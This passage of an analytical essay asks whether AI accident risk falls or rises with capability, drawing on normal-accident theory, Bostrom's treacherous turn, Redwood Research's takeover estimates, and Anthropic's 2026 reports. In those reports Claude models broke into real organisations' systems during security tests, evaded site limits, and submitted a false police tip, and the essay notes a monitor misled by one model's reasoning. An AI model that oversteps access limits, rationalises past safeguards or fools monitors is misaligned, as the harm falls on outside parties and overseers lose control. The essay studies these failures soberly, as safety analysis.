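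Others are less sure. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argues that a smarter model will score better on alignment tests because it is better at predicting what the examiners want. Soares thinks the incidents were warnings of a deeper problem, and that the company just trained the model until the warnings stopped. The blogger thinks some of the incidents may be evidence of deep misalignment and others are "basically mistakes".

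The objection limits what the case can show but doesn't refute the main argument. Ending everyone's jobs does the same harm whether the model misread the request or ignored the warnings, and in both cases the harm grows with the model's access. But a system that conceals its actions becomes harder to supervise as it becomes more capable, while one that makes an honest mistake doesn't try to hide it. Accident risk may therefore rise more slowly than the risk Anthropic describes.

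### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents can also come from the way parts work together, however good each part is. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Another instrument suggested that there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

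Perrow thought that such accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, where small failures can combine in ways nobody planned for and operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, where each event quickly causes the next, with little time or slack for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely spreads before somebody can correct it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

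Testing every part doesn't solve the problem, because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and 100 parts form 4,950. Safety devices can make matters worse, since they are parts too. In 1966 a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

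Knight Capital's loss fits this account well, because several minor faults combined faster than the staff could respond. A firm that connects AI agents to one another and to its payment systems and databases may be building the same kind of system. Even if each agent is excellent, the firm could still have accidents that no test of a single agent would reveal.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known reply. They studied organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, crews train constantly, several people watch for the same problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In a crisis, whoever knows most makes the decisions, whatever their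 rank.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He concluded that the record supported Perrow more than the Berkeley group. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seems to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found a long list of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, for example, a guard in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm was wired wrongly at an airfield in Wisconsin, where it signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off.

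Perrow's theory has weaknesses. Andrew Hopkins, in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), complained that nobody had defined complexity and coupling precisely enough to measure them, so it is too easy to call a system complex after it has failed. The theory also covers fewer accidents than its fame suggests. Perrow attributed the Bhopal gas leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to more ordinary failures and did not count them as normal accidents. The theory doesn't predict accident rates either. Air travel is complex and often tightly coupled, yet its fatal accident rate has fallen for decades.

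For AI, the theory supports the claim that better models alone will not eliminate accidents. It doesn't show that accidents will increase with capability, unless people also use capable models to build more complex and more tightly coupled systems. The Berkeley research suggests that even such systems can be run safely. But aircraft carriers achieve their safety record with a great deal of supervision, and according to the argument from trust, people will reduce supervision when a system seems to work well.

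### Safety measures that only delay failure

In the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures can make the eventual accident worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first. A fall now would break a few bones, but a later one could kill her, so it is wrong to give her the chalk.

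The same reasoning applies to AI if four things are true:

- A serious safety failure is certain to happen. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

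The paper presents this as a puzzle: anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to say which assumption is false.

The claim that failure is certain is the easiest to doubt. If the chance of failure stays at 10 percent a year, a failure will happen eventually. But if the chance starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the total chance of a failure ever happening is only about 19 percent. Cappelen and colleagues would reply that nobody can keep halving the risk, because safety depends on fallible people and machines, and each further improvement is harder than the last. They may be right about systems whose power grows without limit. But if people stop increasing that power, a failure may never happen, and the paper leaves open the possibility that people will choose not to build the most powerful systems.

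The argument also covers only the first failure. The paper gives an example in which this is a mistake. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first attack will be the much larger one on the town, but we will still have saved 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but reply that with AI we can't be sure the later disasters will happen regardless. An early disaster might frighten people into preventing the next one, or a good safety record might attract money that brings the final disaster forward.

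The example of the village fits most AI accidents better. These accidents are frequent and mostly small, and preventing one does not usually make the next one worse. When a driverless car avoids a crash, for example, its later crashes don't become more violent. The paper does not dispute this for ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments or following checklists in aircraft maintenance. Frequent small accidents teach people what to fix, so preventing them could remove the lesson, but an organisation can also learn from errors caught in time if it records them.

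The effect of a safety measure depends largely on whether it makes accidents less likely or less harmful. Chalk makes a fall less likely for now and leads the climber to go higher. Training that makes an AI system's errors rarer can do the same if people respond by giving the system more authority. A net under the climber reduces the harm from a fall at any height. Cappelen and colleagues also mention handles fixed to the rock, which make climbing easier but give the climber something to grab as she falls. They concede that handles could be a good idea even if she climbs higher because of them.

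They are still sceptical about measures that limit damage, partly because these can change the timing of failures. Suppose that damage grows with the square of the number of years before failure, so a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If a measure makes failure equally likely in year 1 and year 9, the average date is still year 5, but the average damage rises to (1 + 81) / 2 = 41 units. The average rises only if damage accelerates over time. If damage grew linearly, the average would not change. The example also assumes that the measure does not reduce the damage itself, which is usually its purpose.

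Backups and limits on access are the closest thing to a safety net for AI agents. If the server had let each researcher's agent stop only that researcher's jobs, the command that ended everyone's evaluations would have done much less harm. But these limits work only if the system can't get around them, and early versions of Mythos Preview several times obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

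## The view that intent, not error, should set the limit

Some writers accept that better systems have fewer accidents, but worry about what people will conclude from this. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence* (2014), describes imagined decades of progress with occasional mishaps. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, or a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators find that the AI misjudged the situation, so engineers build smarter systems, which crash less and kill fewer bystanders. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is, and the statistics support this conclusion.

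Then a research group builds a system with general intelligence. It behaves well in a sealed test environment, and its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent. Anyone who still objects has to argue against a history of false alarms, a clear trend, several large industries and excellent test results. The researchers release the system and it turns on them, because it had its own aims all along and cooperated only while it was too weak to win. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, and describes the pattern as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

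In Bostrom's story, risk also falls and then rises as the system becomes more capable, but the cause is the system's strategy rather than people's trust. When trust brings accident risk back, it does so because people change the system's task, access or supervision. If they kept these the same, the risk would keep falling. Bostrom's system changes its own behavior, because greater capability changes which strategy best serves its aims. Keeping it to its old task helps only as long as it can't break out.

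The warning signs would differ too. As people trust a system with more, they should see more accidents or worse ones, and they can respond by trusting it with less. A treacherous turn comes without warning, so the safety record would look best just before it. The two causes can also combine, since the researchers in Bostrom's scenario release the system because they trust its safety record.

A treacherous turn can happen without a long deception. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it does this by giving helpful answers and earning money. Once it is clever enough, it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. Its designers made an error in writing the goal, but the system aims at the result, so the harm is not an accident in the sense used here.

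### Why hostile aims are harder to manage than errors

Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions, and getting any one of 10 of them wrong would be a disaster. If the system makes errors at random, once in every 1,000 actions, it will make about ten errors, but the chance that any of them falls on one of those 10 actions is only about 1 percent. A hostile system could deliberately get one of the 10 wrong and do everything else correctly. Disaster would then be certain, even though the system's error rate would be ten times lower.

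Hostile aims also undermine testing. If errors are random and the tests resemble real use, 3,000 trials without an error show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The same result would reveal very little about a system that can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each. Staff who check a tenth of all actions will see about a tenth of random errors, but they may see no sabotage if the system can predict which actions they will check.

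After an error, engineers can look for the cause and correct it, and nothing is working against them. A hostile system has a reason to mislead them. Bostrom suggests that one might even malfunction on purpose in a way that reassures them. The engineers would shut it down, believe they had learned something valuable, and place more trust in its successor, which might have similar goals.

This is a reason to base an upper capability limit on intent. Below some level of capability, a hostile system can't do much against its overseers. Above that level it might succeed, and a good record is no longer reassuring. Ordinary errors don't seem to need such a limit, because people can keep measuring and correcting them. Similarly, Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because there is no adversary behind them.

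The contrast doesn't hold for every error, because some can't be corrected afterwards. If an AI system helped a laboratory release a dangerous organism by mistake, finding the fault in the system would not undo the release.

Intent is also very hard to measure. On Bostrom's argument, a safe system and a patient hostile one would both behave well, so we can't tell from good behaviour which we have. This isn't evidence that any particular system is hostile, but it means that a limit based on intent needs some measure besides the system's record.

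### Redwood Research's estimates

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons why the risk should grow. First, more capable systems are more likely to be "egregiously misaligned", meaning they strategically deceive and work against their developers. The main worry is that such systems will do more of their reasoning in a form people can't read, which makes hostile aims harder to find and train out. Second, companies will use more capable systems more widely, give them more access and check their work less. Third, a more capable system is more likely to succeed if it tries to sabotage safety research, escape the company's control or take over after escaping.

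The post also gives rough estimates for three levels of capability, defined by how much the AI speeds up AI research:

| Effect on AI research | Risk, expressed as an equivalent chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Three times faster | 0.25% |
| Ten times faster | 5% |
| Fully automated | 25% |

A figure of 0.25 percent means that all the misalignment risks from such systems, including lesser harms, are together about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of takeover. The author assumes that the company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment but still takes precautions that are useful for other reasons. The author calls the numbers very uncertain, and they are guesses rather than the output of a model.

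The second reason, wider use and greater authority, raises accident risk in the same way. The post doesn't estimate how much each reason contributes. Suppose this one accounts for a fourfold increase between the first two levels, and the other two together account for a further fivefold increase, making twentyfold in total. Accident risk would then also quadruple if the error rate stayed the same, and the error rate would have to fall by three quarters to cancel the increase.

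Greater capability tends to lower the rate of accidental errors, which partly or wholly offsets the risk added by trust in the system. Redwood Research expects no such offset for hostile intent, because the chance that the system is hostile also rises with capability. An upper limit is easier to defend when every factor moves the risk in the same direction.

The right limit is still hard to determine. Redwood Research discusses "trustedness evaluations", which test whether a model could plausibly be egregiously misaligned, based partly on how much it can reason without writing its reasoning down. But the author expects the chance of such misalignment to pass 5 percent well before the overall risk becomes comparable to a 3 percent chance of takeover. A limit set where hostile intent first becomes plausible would therefore exclude many systems that are not yet very dangerous. The author is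 less confident in this order if models continue to reason in readable text.

### The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests

The argument from intent and the argument from competence both depend on our being able to tell an error from a hostile act. A series of incidents at Anthropic in 2026 shows how hard this can be.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems without permission.

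The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that built the exercises had left a connection open. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking because the tests were meant to measure what they could do.

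Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded data about its users and deleted a record. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into another company's systems, but stopped after recognising that the company was real.

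Anthropic first blamed the incidents mainly on how the tests were set up and run, and less on the models. The models had false information about their situation, their task was to attack a target, and none of them seemed to pursue a goal of its own. Security exercises also often include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear proof that something is wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise raised the question of how AI companies secure their test environments.

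On this reading, these were familiar accidents in which somebody leaves a connection open and the system lacks an important fact. They even gave some support to the idea that capability makes systems safer, since the newest of the three models was the only one to stop by itself when it saw that its target was real. Anthropic noted this pattern but warned against concluding much from three cases.

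Anthropic changed its view over the next six weeks. On 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported signs of motivated reasoning and recklessness, though it said the test set-up had also contributed. It mentioned a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, where Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions. The testers there had deliberately given it internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain that case.

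On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July interpretation. The company regretted making such strong claims about what its models believed, based only on what they said they believed. It now found two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

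### How Anthropic reached its new view

The researchers looked most closely at Mythos 5, which had often written during the incident that it was inside a simulation. To test whether it could have recognized that the system was real, they showed each piece of information it had received, by itself, to a separate copy of the model. These copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's written reasoning had clearly done so only 1 percent of the time.

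This comparison is weaker evidence against Mythos 5 than it looks, because the copies did not have the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access. Suppose the model began 99 percent sure that everything was simulated. A sign ten times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation should raise the chance that the systems were real from 1 percent to only about 9 percent, so dismissing one such sign is reasonable. But three independent signs of that strength should raise the chance to about 91 percent, and Mythos 5 saw many signs over a session of more than 1,800 actions. The signs were not fully independent, since a very thorough simulation would produce them all. Some of the model's errors also came from simple ignorance, as when it concluded from the date, 2026, that the environment was staged.

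The reruns are stronger evidence. Researchers reran the model from a point just before it committed to its plan, after editing what it could see. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. Yet it went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without those signs. If an honest mistake about the simulation had been driving its behaviour, correcting the mistake should have changed what it did.

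A fully explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, although in 22 percent of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminders of the exercise's limits worked mainly when they were recent. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Researchers suspect that the model's recent activity made it more likely to keep going.

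The researchers also paused the session at many points to ask the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it chose its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88 percent of answers. That figure later fell close to zero and was still there when the model published the package. When the researchers asked why it was continuing despite some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or cut back its actions only 7 percent of the time. It admitted possible harm 27 percent of the time when they described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

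Finally, the researchers used interpretability tools, which are meant to describe what a model's internal activity represents. Of 234 actions in which the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated, 44 showed an internal signal that those surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce made-up explanations. The researchers found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

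### Four models and what stopped them

The models involved behaved quite differently:

| Model | How it described the systems it attacked | What stopped it in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | An explicit statement that the system was real |
| Research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | An explicit statement that the system was real, or a way to give up the task |
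| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Clear signs that it lacked permission |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Not tested |

Opus 4.7 had correctly identified the company as real, so more evidence made almost no difference. It acted against the company in 69 percent of unedited reruns, and in 67 percent when researchers added a record showing the business was years old. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the figure to 23 percent, and most of the remaining activity was reading pages. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The model had rarely considered whether it had permission, and when researchers asked who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had.

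The research model had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer. When researchers gave it a way to end the task without a penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline. But its decision to stop after recognising a real company was probably luck, because when researchers reran that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. This removes most of the support for the encouraging pattern seen in July.

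The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, so it couldn't complete the exercise. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then broke into another organisation's system. A working command would probably have prevented this, which makes the incident the closest of the four to an ordinary accident.

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 percent of runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. The five other models, all released before those two, did so in 12 to 39 percent. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another AI model was trying to provoke bad behaviour.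 In every harmful run, the model's output also correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake.

Recklessness didn't rise or fall steadily with capability. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of the models, but less reckless than Mythos 5. In a separate simulation of ordinary programming work, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, tried to break out of its restricted environment in 70 percent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Training seems to matter at least as much as capability.

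### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes incidents on real websites. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind an access restriction or a fee, and got around limits on their own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and the behaviour was much less serious than in the earlier break-ins.

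In the best-known case, researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On 18 July the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

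Nothing suggests that the model was trying to mislead detectives. It was doing what researchers had asked, though somebody should have told it not to do so on that page, and it failed to see why a police form is different from a practice form. A model didn't need to be very capable to make this error of judgment. It only needed to be able to submit forms to the live internet.

The incidents where a model got around a restriction are harder to describe as mistakes. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model which can't complete a task works around the obstacle instead of stopping. The workaround is deliberate, even if any harm is unintended. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

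### Between negligence and intent

Criminal law has long dealt with people who cause harm without wanting to. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, which influenced the criminal laws of many US states, distinguishes four states of mind. A person acts purposely when they mean to cause harm, and knowingly when they are practically certain that they will cause it. A reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it. A negligent person isn't aware of such a risk but should be.

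A driver who doesn't notice a school crossing is negligent, and one who sees the children and speeds up to get through first is reckless. Neither wants to hit anyone, but a warning sign might help the negligent driver and would do little for the reckless one.

By this standard, Opus 4.7 looks more negligent than reckless, although Anthropic calls its attack reckless. Its reasoning rarely addressed whether it had permission, and it mostly held back once it saw a notice. Mythos 5 is a better example of recklessness. Early on, it wrote that if the internet were real, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated and continued.

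The law also has a rule for people who avoid learning an unwelcome fact. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. Anthropic couldn't establish whether Mythos 5 actually believed it was in a simulation. A court has to infer a defendant's beliefs from words and conduct. Anthropic could also rerun the conduct with different evidence and inspect the model's internal activity, but its researchers still sometimes disagreed.

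The comparison with law is limited because legal categories exist to assign blame and punishment to people. For AI systems, the categories are mainly useful for predicting which remedy will work. Better information can correct a negligent system. A reckless one may need different training, or a barrier that holds even if the system rationalizes crossing it, while a hostile one will look for a way around the barrier.

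Like a hostile system, a reckless one can mislead its supervisors, even without planning to. The models in the four break-ins did not try to conceal what they had done. But when Anthropic later ran one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 session, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the model's reasoning from the session, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

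The models' harmful actions came mostly when a task was blocked or impossible, rather than at random or at moments chosen to do the most harm. Safeguards block tasks by design, so a persistent system will tend to cause trouble where people have put protections. The earlier example with 10 important actions out of 10,000 would then underestimate the danger, because it assumes errors are no more likely on those actions than on others.

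On the other hand, recklessness seems to respond to correction. When Anthropic gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 more practice in respecting limits, its average score for biased reasoning fell to about 2.8 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best, compared with about 4.1 for the released version. This suggests that people can treat recklessness as an engineering problem, provided they find out about it. In July, Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

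### The dispute over the word "accident"

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks that dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse does harm. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, he argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable, even though people saw the risk and failed to take it seriously. He writes, "A known side-effect is not an accident." "Misuse" suggests a villain, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects the danger to come mostly from people who, under pressure from competitors, accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

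Several readers replied that the word "accident" doesn't excuse anyone. John Wentworth associates it with industrial accidents, where the risk was often obvious and nobody dealt with it. Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it suggests that no person or company was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but worried that people would just ask developers to be more careful and ignore the incentives that make them careless.

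Steven Byrnes defended the distinction because many newcomers assume that a warning about AI killing everyone must be about a person who wants that to happen, and there has to be a word for the case where nobody does. He also noted that the US presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame.

Evan Murphy suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence". Rob Bensinger objected that a researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was for someone else. The term also draws attention to the developer's psychology and away from the AI's properties. Bensinger also complained that "accident" sounds minor.

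The recklessness Murphy described in developers can be connected to the recklessness Anthropic described in models. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on exercises that, for example, reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its task. The second did not do these exercises, and it also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on tests of behaviour, though within the normal range of variation, and Anthropic chose it because staff found it much more usable. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake made with imperfect information.

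Nobody at Anthropic wanted a break-in, so this wasn't misuse. But the company traded a little measured safety for convenience, which is the kind of decision Krueger worries about. Shah's reply also applies, because people can call the result an accident and still criticise the decision.

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, raises a different difficulty. She sorts disasters by who wanted them: people in cases of misuse, the AI in cases of misalignment, and nobody with power in cases of accident. She describes a likely scenario that doesn't fit these categories well, in which AI gives some people what they want by using up future or distant resources that they don't care about. The AI does what those people intended, but others are harmed.

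The definition of "accident" also affects whether accident risk appears to rise with capability. A forum post called *Proposal* recommends describing the danger from unaligned AI as accident risk, and Guest and colleagues use "accident" in a similarly broad way. Under this broad definition, Bostrom's treacherous turn is an accident, so accident risk could rise steeply at high capability even if people never trusted the system with more. Under the narrower definition used here, the same event counts as hostile intent, and accident risk could keep falling while the total danger grew. The Mythos 5 break-in is an accident under the narrower definition only if the model wasn't aiming to harm the outside companies. Anthropic's evidence suggests it wasn't, since the model kept to its exercise throughout, but that conclusion depends on what the model took those companies to be.

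## When accident risk falls, rises or does both

Accident risk is the number of actions multiplied by the error rate, the share of errors that aren't stopped and the severity of those errors. If a system has no hostile aims, the argument from competence and the argument from trust differ mainly over how fast these factors change as capability grows. Risk falls only if the error rate shrinks by a larger factor than the product of the other three grows.

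How much growth in the other factors a lower error rate can offset depends on the ratio between the old and new rates, which is easy to misjudge from a chart of error rates. A drop from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is less than one percentage point, but it can offset twice as much growth as a four-point drop from 5 percent to 1 percent, because it cuts the rate tenfold rather than fivefold.

Suppose the error rate halves every time capability doubles, while the product of the other factors grows by 50 percent. Accident risk then falls by 25 percent with each doubling. If the product triples instead, the risk rises by 50 percent with each doubling. Risk can fall and then return only if the product at first grows too slowly to offset the drop in errors, and later grows fast enough to outweigh it. That could happen because the last errors are harder to remove than the first, or because people extend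 a system's authority in large steps.

### A worked example

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent makes 1,000 decisions a month and gets 5 percent of them wrong. Staff check its work closely and miss 5 percent of the errors. Each missed error costs $100, so the expected loss is $250 a month. A better model cuts the error rate to 1 percent and the expected loss to $50 a month.

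The retailer then lets the agent order stock from suppliers as well. The agent now takes 10,000 actions a month, staff miss 80 percent of its errors, and each missed error costs $1,000. Later, the retailer extends the agent's authority again and stops checking its work.

| Agent's authority | Actions | Error rate | Errors missed | Cost of each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds only | 1,000 | 5% | 5% | $100 | $250 |
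| Refunds only | 1,000 | 1% | 5% | $100 | $50 |
| First extension | 10,000 | 1% | 80% | $1,000 | $80,000 |
| First extension | 10,000 | 0.1% | 80% | $1,000 | $8,000 |
| First extension | 10,000 | 0.01% | 80% | $1,000 | $800 |
| Second extension | 100,000 | 0.01% | 100% | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The first extension multiplied the number of actions by 10, the share of errors missed by 16 and the cost of each missed error by 10, so the loss rose 1,600-fold. To bring the loss back to $50, the agent would have to make only one error in 160,000 actions. Better models reduce the loss to $8,000 and then to $800, but with each extension the decline starts again from a higher loss.

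Between extensions, the retailer's losses fell with every new model, but they increased 400-fold from the first month to the last.

Weaker supervision can't keep producing such increases indefinitely, because the share of missed errors can't exceed 100 percent. If checks initially miss 5 percent of errors, ending all checks can multiply the loss by at most 20, and the first extension had already multiplied it by 16. Later increases have to come mostly from more actions or more harmful errors.

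### Worthwhile harm and the dangerous valley

Giving an agent more to do can be worthwhile even if it increases losses from accidents. Suppose each action is worth $2 to the retailer when the agent only handles refunds, and $20 on average once it also orders stock. The total benefit rises from $2,000 to $200,000 a month. At a 1 percent error rate, the first extension adds almost $80,000 a month to the retailer's losses but still leaves it about $118,000 a month better off.

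At a 5 percent error rate, errors under the same extension would have cost $400,000, twice what the extension brought in. The extension becomes profitable when the error rate drops below about 2.5 percent. An improvement from 3 percent to 2 percent would therefore raise the expected loss from $150 to $160,000, because a sensible retailer would then have a reason to extend the agent's authority.

This assumes that the retailer bears the full cost of errors. If customers and suppliers bear three quarters of it, the retailer profits from the extension at any error rate below about 10 percent. At 5 percent, the retailer gains $200,000 a month and pays $100,000 for errors, but customers and suppliers lose $300,000, leaving a combined net loss of $200,000.

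When the error rate is between about 2.5 and 10 percent, the extension is worthwhile for the retailer but not for everyone together. This is a version of the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues describe for alignment. They attribute the valley to externalities, the costs a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. A developer can enter the valley even after judging the risk correctly, although they add that one who misjudges it could do so unwittingly. They also think the problem can arise before release, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training a system that might be dangerous even in the laboratory.

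Most of the proposed remedies change who makes the decision or what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose. A government that licenses AI systems gains less from a release than the developer does, so it has less reason to accept the risk. Developers could promise to share any profits above a very high threshold, which would bring their gains closer to society's. Better security would stop reckless groups from stealing a model and releasing it themselves. Making the retailer pay for every error would move its threshold back to 2.5 percent.

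### A model of risk compensation

The retailer had only a few levels of authority to choose from. Trammell (2024) considers an operator who can choose any level of use, and asks what happens when somebody else makes the system safer. The running example in this Effective Altruism Forum post, *Notes on risk compensation*, is an AI developer whose system either causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or does no harm.

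The model has three quantities. C is use, meaning how capable the system is, how widely the developer deploys it, or both. S is the amount of safety work. The third, k, is the value the developer puts on going without the system, on a scale where the catastrophe counts as zero. If nothing goes wrong, the outcome is worth C + k. The chance that nothing goes wrong is

survival = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. More use lowers this chance and more safety raises it. The developer picks C to make the expected value as large as possible:

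expected value = (C + k) × exp(−C/S)

A little more use raises the value of surviving by a proportion of 1/(C + k) for each unit, and lowers the chance of surviving by a proportion of 1/S. The best level of use is where these are equal, so C + k = S, or C = S − k. If S is less than k, the developer does best not to use the system at all. Putting the best level back into the formula for survival gives

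survival = exp(k/S − 1)

When k is positive, this falls as S rises, so safety work makes the catastrophe more likely. The table shows the results for k = 1, with no limit on use and with use capped at 3.

| Safety (S) | Use, no cap | Survival, no cap | Use, cap of 3 | Survival, cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
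| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

When safety doubles from 2 to 4, the developer could double its use from 1 to 2 and keep the chance of survival at 61 percent. But at 2, another unit of use would raise the value of surviving by a third and lower the chance of survival by only a quarter, so the developer increases its use to 3.

The developer's choice makes sense by its own standards, because its expected value rises from 1 to 1.21 and then to 1.89 as safety goes from 1 to 2 to 4. It accepts a 53 percent chance of catastrophe in exchange for a chance at a world it values four times as highly as the one without the system. Most people would probably refuse that bet, but the catastrophe would affect them too.

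The result depends on the value assumed for k. If k is zero, meaning the developer thinks going without AI is as bad as the catastrophe, the chance of survival stays at 37 percent no matter how much safety work anyone does. If k is negative, safety work helps. Trammell considers a positive k more typical.

The formula for survival matters too. Trammell writes that all the results also hold if survival is S/(C + S), but under that formula no level of use is best. Once S exceeds k, more use always raises the expected value, so the developer would increase use without limit and survival would fall towards zero. The percentages in the table are therefore only an illustration. More generally, safety work can let a developer use a system more for the same loss of survival, so the developer may choose more use and less survival. Trammell compares this to a better way of growing carrots, which makes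 carrots cheaper and might lead a shopper to buy fewer potatoes.

If outsiders improve safety after the developer has set its level of use, the chance of survival rises and stays higher until the developer adjusts that level. The model does not account for the possibility that the developer may do less safety work of its own when others do more.

### Why safer aircraft did not lead to reckless flying

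With a cap of 3, survival stops falling when S reaches 4, which is the cap plus k. At that point the developer is using the system as much as it could want to, so further safety work only reduces the risk.

Trammell thinks air travel fits this case. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Making aircraft safe enough for ordinary passengers therefore raised the number of crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer without leading airlines to fly recklessly, because doing so would bring passengers little benefit, perhaps a slightly cheaper ticket and no safety video.

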